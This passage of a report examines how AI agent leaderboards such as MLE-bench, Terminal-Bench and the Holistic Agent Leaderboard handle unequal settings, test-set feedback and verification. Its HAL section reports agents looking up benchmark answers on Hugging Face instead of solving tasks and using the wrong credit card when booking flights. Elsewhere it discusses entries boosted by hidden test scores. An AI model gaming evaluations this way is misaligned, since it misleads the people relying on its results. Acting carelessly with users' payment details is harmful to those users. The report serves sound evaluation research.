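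Correcting for the differences using effects measured on other systems can leave the order of two agents uncertain. Suppose one agent scores 50% in 12 hours and another scores 56% in 24. Among the systems tested on one GPU, doubling the time added between 1.5 and 9.3 points. A gain in that range would give the first agent between 51.5% and 59.3% with 24 hours, anywhere from 4.5 points behind the second to 3.3 points ahead.

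Correcting for several differences in settings at once is less reliable than correcting for one, because the effects may not be additive. AIRA2's medal rate with one GPU and 24 hours was 41.1%. Using eight GPUs for 24 hours raised it by 16.7 points, and using one GPU for 72 hours raised it by 10. Adding both gains to the original rate predicts 67.8% for eight GPUs and 72 hours. The actual rate was 61.1%, though this shortfall is within the noise.

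More runs are needed, and there are three useful kinds.

The first is a shared reference setup. Each team would run its agent under its own conditions and again under conditions that are the same for every team. The reference scores would then be comparable, and the difference between a team's two scores would measure how much its agent gains from its preferred setup, which no published correction can measure.

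A reference setup has to use little compute and run on hardware that is easy to get. Three runs of the Lite competitions with a 12-hour limit take 792 GPU hours, about a seventh of the 5,400 needed for the full benchmark at the default limit. But Lite contains only Low-complexity competitions, and the strongest systems in the matched rerun hardly differed on the easiest tasks. A fixed set of 22 competitions from all three levels would take the same GPU time and probably separate those systems better. The GPU should be one that most teams can rent, which rules out the A10 if it is still as scarce as when OpenAI ran its human baseline.

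The reference setup would understate the abilities of some agents because they were tuned for different conditions. MARS, for example, tuned its speed bonus for 24-hour runs on an A100. This is a good reason to publish a score from the agent's own setup, which shows what it can do, along with one from the reference setup for comparison with other agents.

Teams can also report scores at several time limits. Dong and colleagues propose plotting success against the deadline, with the hardware and compute limits stated. Teams that prefer different limits can then compare their agents at any limit both have tested, provided their hardware is similar. On MLE-bench, each point should come from separate runs, because agents plan around the deadline they expect. Separate runs of 6, 12 and 24 hours take 42 hours per competition, 75% more than a 24-hour run alone. Three seeds of Lite would take 2,772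 GPU hours instead of 1,584.

The remaining option is to rerun other teams' systems under one's own conditions. This is the most direct way to support a claim that a new system is better, and a team can do it without anyone else's cooperation. Zhu and Cai recommend giving a multi-agent system and a single agent the same total budget for the model and tools when comparing them. Otherwise the multi-agent system may win only because it searches more.

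Many teams rerun AIDE as a baseline, but beating a design from 2024 no longer proves much. One long session with an ordinary coding agent, like Malena, is simple to set up and much harder to beat. The report needs to record how the baseline was run, including its reasoning effort and any fixes, so that readers can judge whether it had a fair chance.

Two teams that both rerun AIDE can compare their new systems by their leads over AIDE only if a change of setup affects AIDE and the new systems equally. The time-limit experiments suggest that it doesn't. AIDE with GPT-4o gained 1.5 points per doubling of the time limit, while newer systems on one GPU gained about six or more. A longer limit would therefore widen a new system's lead over AIDE even if the system's design stayed the same.

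A team that can do only one extra set of runs should, for now, rerun a strong baseline, because a reference score is of little use until other teams have one too. Once several teams have one, a reference score becomes the better choice, because each new score can be compared with all the earlier ones without rerunning the earlier systems.

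## How leaderboards can handle unequal settings

Even if every team reports its settings in full, the people who run a leaderboard still have to decide whether to rank a 12-hour run on one GPU alongside a 24-hour run on two. There are four main policies:

| Policy | How it works | Main cost | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table with a column for each setting | Teams choose their settings and report them, and readers make allowances | Very little, since teams fill in the columns | Teams can fill in a column wrongly, and people drop columns when they copy scores |
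| Separate tables by type of access | The organiser ranks an entry only against others with the same access | Someone has to check where each entry belongs | A team that hides its access can stay in the main table |
| One fixed setup | Entrants run their own agents under the organiser's limits | Entrants need the right machine, and the organiser has to check compliance | Any setting that the rules leave out can still vary |
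| Central runs | The organiser runs every agent | The organiser pays for the computing and has to get every agent working | Long tasks cost too much, and some companies won't hand over their agents |

### The dispute over MLE-bench

Until March 2026, OpenAI listed all MLE-bench entries in one table, with columns for running time and source code availability. Commenters objected to LoongFlow's use of hidden test scores. In response, the maintainer who accepted hundredwz's submission on 20 February pointed to the source code column but didn't require teams to publish code or full details of their methods.

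On 23 March, OpenAI moved LoongFlow and Disarray to a separate table called "Additional Submissions". The top score in the main table fell from Disarray's 77.8% to Famou-Agent 2.0's 64.4%.

Copies of the leaderboard from different weeks therefore differ. A 26-entry version still circulating in April has both systems in the main table but lacks four entries that were there by late March, so it dates from between 20 February and 23 March. PiEvolve's 24-hour entry is tied for third in that version but was tied for fourth after the move.

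Within days of the move, a commenter on the benchmark's GitHub repository proposed going back to one table, with extra columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback. The commenter had already filled in those columns from the teams' papers, code and submission notes. Meanwhile, other volunteers were examining Cobra Agent's entry, which would have taken first place in the main table.

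On 24 April, OpenAI paused submissions while it revised the process. BenMyoung responded the next day that the Cobra Agent team would update its entry once the new criteria were out. On 14 May, warlockee submitted Orze's results anyway to put them on record. The submission opens by stating that the scaffold showed the agent no "signals derived from the held-out test set" while it worked. The formal wording suggests this statement came from a submission form. Such a statement makes it harder for a team to use test scores without disclosing it, but doesn't rule out a medal stop.

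Both submissions were still open around 20 June, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the new criteria or reopened the leaderboard since then.

The planned second version of the benchmark hasn't resolved the problem either. By September 2025, the maintainers were saving corrections for that version, and they promised a leaderboard column to show which version each result used. OpenAI has used MLE-Bench Revised in its system cards since July 2026, but that benchmark replaces many of the original competitions, and there is no public indication that other teams can submit results on it.

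Teams still report results on the original 75 competitions, but they do so in papers, where each team chooses which rivals to list. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes its 76.0% as "the highest medal rate reported on the complete benchmark". Disarray scored 77.8%, but the paper follows the official leaderboard and excludes entries that used test-set feedback. It does include KAPSO, which stops at its first medal. The agent also had 48 hours per competition to reach 76.0%. With 24 hours, it scored 70.7%, level with its rival AIBuildAI-2.

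Chen and colleagues, who built AiScientist, present leaderboard scores only as "contextual references" next to the results of the systems they ran themselves.

### The case for a separate table and the case for one

AtrixTang, the commenter who called LoongFlow's method data leakage, wanted a separate "Oracle / Skyline" leaderboard for systems that use private test scores. The argument is that using these scores changes the task. An agent with a faster GPU still has to find a solution that works on data it hasn't seen, and anyone who wants the same result in practice can rent the same GPU. The answers to an unsolved problem aren't available in practice, so a score that depends on them is a poor guide to how useful the agent would be. A label in a shared table would tell readers about the feedback, but AtrixTang distinguished transparency from validity, and the table would still rank two different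 abilities against each other.

The commenter who wanted a single table replied that the main table had never been a fair comparison. Its entries differed widely in computing power, some systems searched the web, and others came with a library of recommended models. Nobody had shown that test-set feedback raised scores more than these advantages did.

The commenter also objected that OpenAI had penalized teams for being open. LoongFlow's team had published its code, and Disarray's had reported its feedback. KAPSO stayed in the main table even though its paper disclosed the medal stop, and so did FM-Agent, whose published code scored candidates on the test set. Entries that nobody could check also stayed. Applying the rule consistently would require auditing every submission, which the commenter considered impractical.

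The measurements partly support the commenter on the size of the effects. Choosing the final submission by test score added 3.1 points for a single agent, whereas going from one GPU to eight added 16.7 points for AIRA2. Nobody has measured the effect of steering a whole search by test scores, which could be much larger. But AtrixTang's argument doesn't depend on size, because no user of the agent could get even a small gain from the hidden answers.

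AtrixTang has no good answer on enforcement, though. The separation gives teams these outcomes:

| | Team discloses its method | Team keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Used test-set feedback | Separate table | Main table |
| Used only a format check | Main table | Main table |

Teams that used test-set feedback benefit from not disclosing it, and other teams gain nothing by publishing their code. A single table with columns for the settings would weaken the incentive to hide feedback but not remove it, because a tick under "test-set feedback" also makes a score look worse. Orze's submission already describes Disarray as "disqualified", although OpenAI had only moved it.

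A better rule would put entries that outsiders can't check in a separate category. Teams would then have to provide evidence to enter the main table, which would give honest teams a reason to do so. By the commenter's count, 13 of the main entries lacked full code in March 2026. To stay in the main table, those teams would have had to publish more or show their evidence to the maintainers.

### How much work it takes to check an entry

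The review of Cobra Agent shows how much volunteers can accomplish. They questioned the team for weeks, and the team published code from five competitions. In one of these, AI4Code, entrants put the shuffled cells of a programming notebook back in order. Cobra Agent scored between 0.855 and 0.861, above the bronze threshold of 0.853. No other agent had scored above 0.836.

A commenter found that the published code made the same six design choices as the winning Kaggle solution from 2022. The code also trained a different model from the one BenMyoung had named as the final choice, although the team had already explained that models varied between its three runs.

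None of this proves that the agent saw the winning solution. BenMyoung had said the agent didn't search the web, and the commenter acknowledged that a language model could have learned the approach from public Kaggle material during training. The commenter asked whether the agent had used stored solution templates and requested its logs for AI4Code. BenMyoung's next comment was about the pause and didn't address either point. The team had said earlier that it didn't plan to share logs.

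The volunteers read the code closely but couldn't tell where the idea came from. A full record of the agent's prompts, web requests and reasoning could probably have shown whether the idea came from stored or downloaded material.

### Which settings suit columns

A leaderboard can use separate tables for different levels of grader access because there are only a few. Hardware and time limits vary too much for separate tables and are better listed in columns. In the commenter's table, the 22 main entries from teams other than OpenAI had 15 different combinations of GPU and time limit, and no combination had more than three entries, so ranking each combination separately would leave almost nothing to compare.

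Outside knowledge is harder to classify. The commenter found that 15 of the 22 entries used it and four didn't, but couldn't tell for the other three. A separate table for the 15 would still mix systems that search the web with systems that include a library.

Leaderboard columns need precise definitions. Cobra Agent's website described its sandbox as having "no network access", but the agent downloaded pretrained models while it worked. BenMyoung explained that the phrase meant the agent didn't search the web, and the team corrected the wording. In a network access column, this team could have entered "no" in good faith, while another team with the same setup entered "yes".

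People can drop even well-defined columns when they copy scores. In June 2026, Kim and colleagues copied scores from the leaderboard into their table of rival agents, along with each agent's language model and running time. They left out hardware, which the leaderboard didn't list. The Pro² Agent team added a hardware column but left KAPSO's GPU blank, although it was public.

Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a third-party registry, lists the top MLE-bench score as about 17% and credits it to AIDE with Claude 3.5. AIDE got that score with o1-preview, and scored 7.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A registry that names the wrong model can easily omit a footnote about test-set feedback.

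### A fixed limit on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench's maintainers set a time limit for each task and publish a command that entrants can run to apply the limits. In September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted a score for its agent, OB-1, that seemed high enough for first place. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company had changed the limit to 30 minutes for every task. Most tasks normally had a five-minute limit, so OB-1 got more time on 75 tasks, the same on two and less on three.

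The maintainers believed this was an honest mistake. They replaced OB-1's score with a footnote and asked for a new submission with the correct limits. They announced this on 9 September, and by the next day OB-1 had resubmitted and was back in first place. The maintainers couldn't have known without a rerun that the extra time hadn't decided its rank.

The maintainers also clarified the rules in their documentation and wrote a checklist for approving submissions. They planned an optional validation process for agents whose results others can reproduce. The checklist is probably the most useful of these measures, because a published command doesn't stop anyone from changing the limits, and the maintainers found the problem only when they looked closely.

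OB-1's team could respond quickly because most Terminal-Bench tasks take minutes. On MLE-bench, a team that had used the wrong time limit would have to repeat 5,400 GPU hours of runs, which would take four weeks on eight GPUs.

A fixed setup also has to cover every setting that matters. Terminal-Bench had strict time limits and a recommended amount of memory for each task, but Anthropic found that scores still depended on whether the software killed a task the moment it exceeded that amount.

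A rule requiring MLE-bench's default machine and 24-hour limit would have excluded all but one of the 22 main entries from other teams in March 2026. The exception was Operand ensemble, which scored 39.6%. A rule requiring only the 24-hour limit would have kept 15 of the 22.

The choice of limit would also affect which system ranks first. *ScienceFlow* reports a medal rate of 70.2% using up to two GPUs per competition, ahead of 65.3% for the newest version of MLEvolve, which ran on one H200 for 12 hours. The paper estimates that ScienceFlow would have scored 63.6% with at most one GPU per competition, below MLEvolve. This estimate is probably too low because it comes from records of the original runs and apparently counts medals won with two GPUs as lost. An agent that knew it had one GPU could have planned for it.

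### Central runs and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

When the organiser runs every agent, nobody has to rely on entrants to report their own settings. This is fairly cheap for tests where a model only answers questions. The Open LLM Leaderboard had results for 4,576 models on six benchmarks by the time it stopped taking submissions in early 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). All the results came from the same public evaluation software.

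Agents are harder to run this way because each one comes with its own software and needs an environment to act in. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) presents a system that runs them this way on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. A team wraps its agent in a single Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. The leaderboard's software supplies the tasks, starts the virtual machines, scores the answers, and records each language model call and its cost.

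A leaderboard that runs every model itself can change one factor at a time. Before one such leaderboard did its runs, only two of its nine benchmarks had results for at least four of its models under the same scaffold. Its runs also showed that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy more often than not, which would have been very hard to see in results that teams had produced themselves.

Kapoor and colleagues then used a language model to help them search the logs from four of the benchmarks. They found several problems that the scores alone had hidden:

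- Some agents looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face to find the answers instead of solving the task.
- Some used the wrong credit card when booking flights.
- One scaffold for a customer service benchmark had access to leaked data. The team discovered this after paying for the runs and had to discard the results.
- One benchmark told agents not to guess, so some models withheld correct answers because they weren't certain.

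Central runs don't remove every source of variation. The team found that some providers replaced the model behind a name without notice, and that intermediaries could serve differently compressed versions of the same model. The team also modified some scaffolds to stop them from failing. These changes raise the same fairness problem as rerunning a rival's system, because an organiser may repair some agents better than others.

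The main obstacle for MLE-bench is cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. In the matched rerun with GLM 5.2, an MLE-bench run cost at least $26 with AiScientist and $36 with Malena, including the GPU. Running all 75 competitions with three seeds would cost about $5,900 to $8,100 per system, so $40,000 would pay for only five to seven systems. It would pay for far fewer with more expensive models. A system that spent KAPSO's limit of $200 on every run would cost $45,000 by itself.

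Time is also a problem. Kapoor and colleagues cut their evaluations from weeks to hours by using hundreds of machines at once, but an MLE-bench run can take up to 24 hours, and adding machines doesn't shorten it. Running all 28 systems from the main table three times, with one GPU each, would take about 151,000 GPU hours, or nine weeks on 100 GPUs.

An organiser could get many of the benefits for less by collecting entrants' logs and searching them in the same way. The logs would have to include the scaffold's activity as well as the agent's, because a medal stop happens in the scaffold.

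Entrants could omit or edit parts of their logs, so the organiser would still need to rerun some agents. One pass through the 22 Lite competitions takes 528 GPU hours, about a tenth of a full evaluation, and would cost roughly $600 to $800 at the prices above. The leaderboard's standard error for three passes through Lite is usually between 1.5 and 3 points, so a single pass typically scores within about five points of a system's average. A single pass is too imprecise to rank close rivals, but it could reveal a score that was 15 points too high. Companies that don't publish their code could give the organiser private access for the check.
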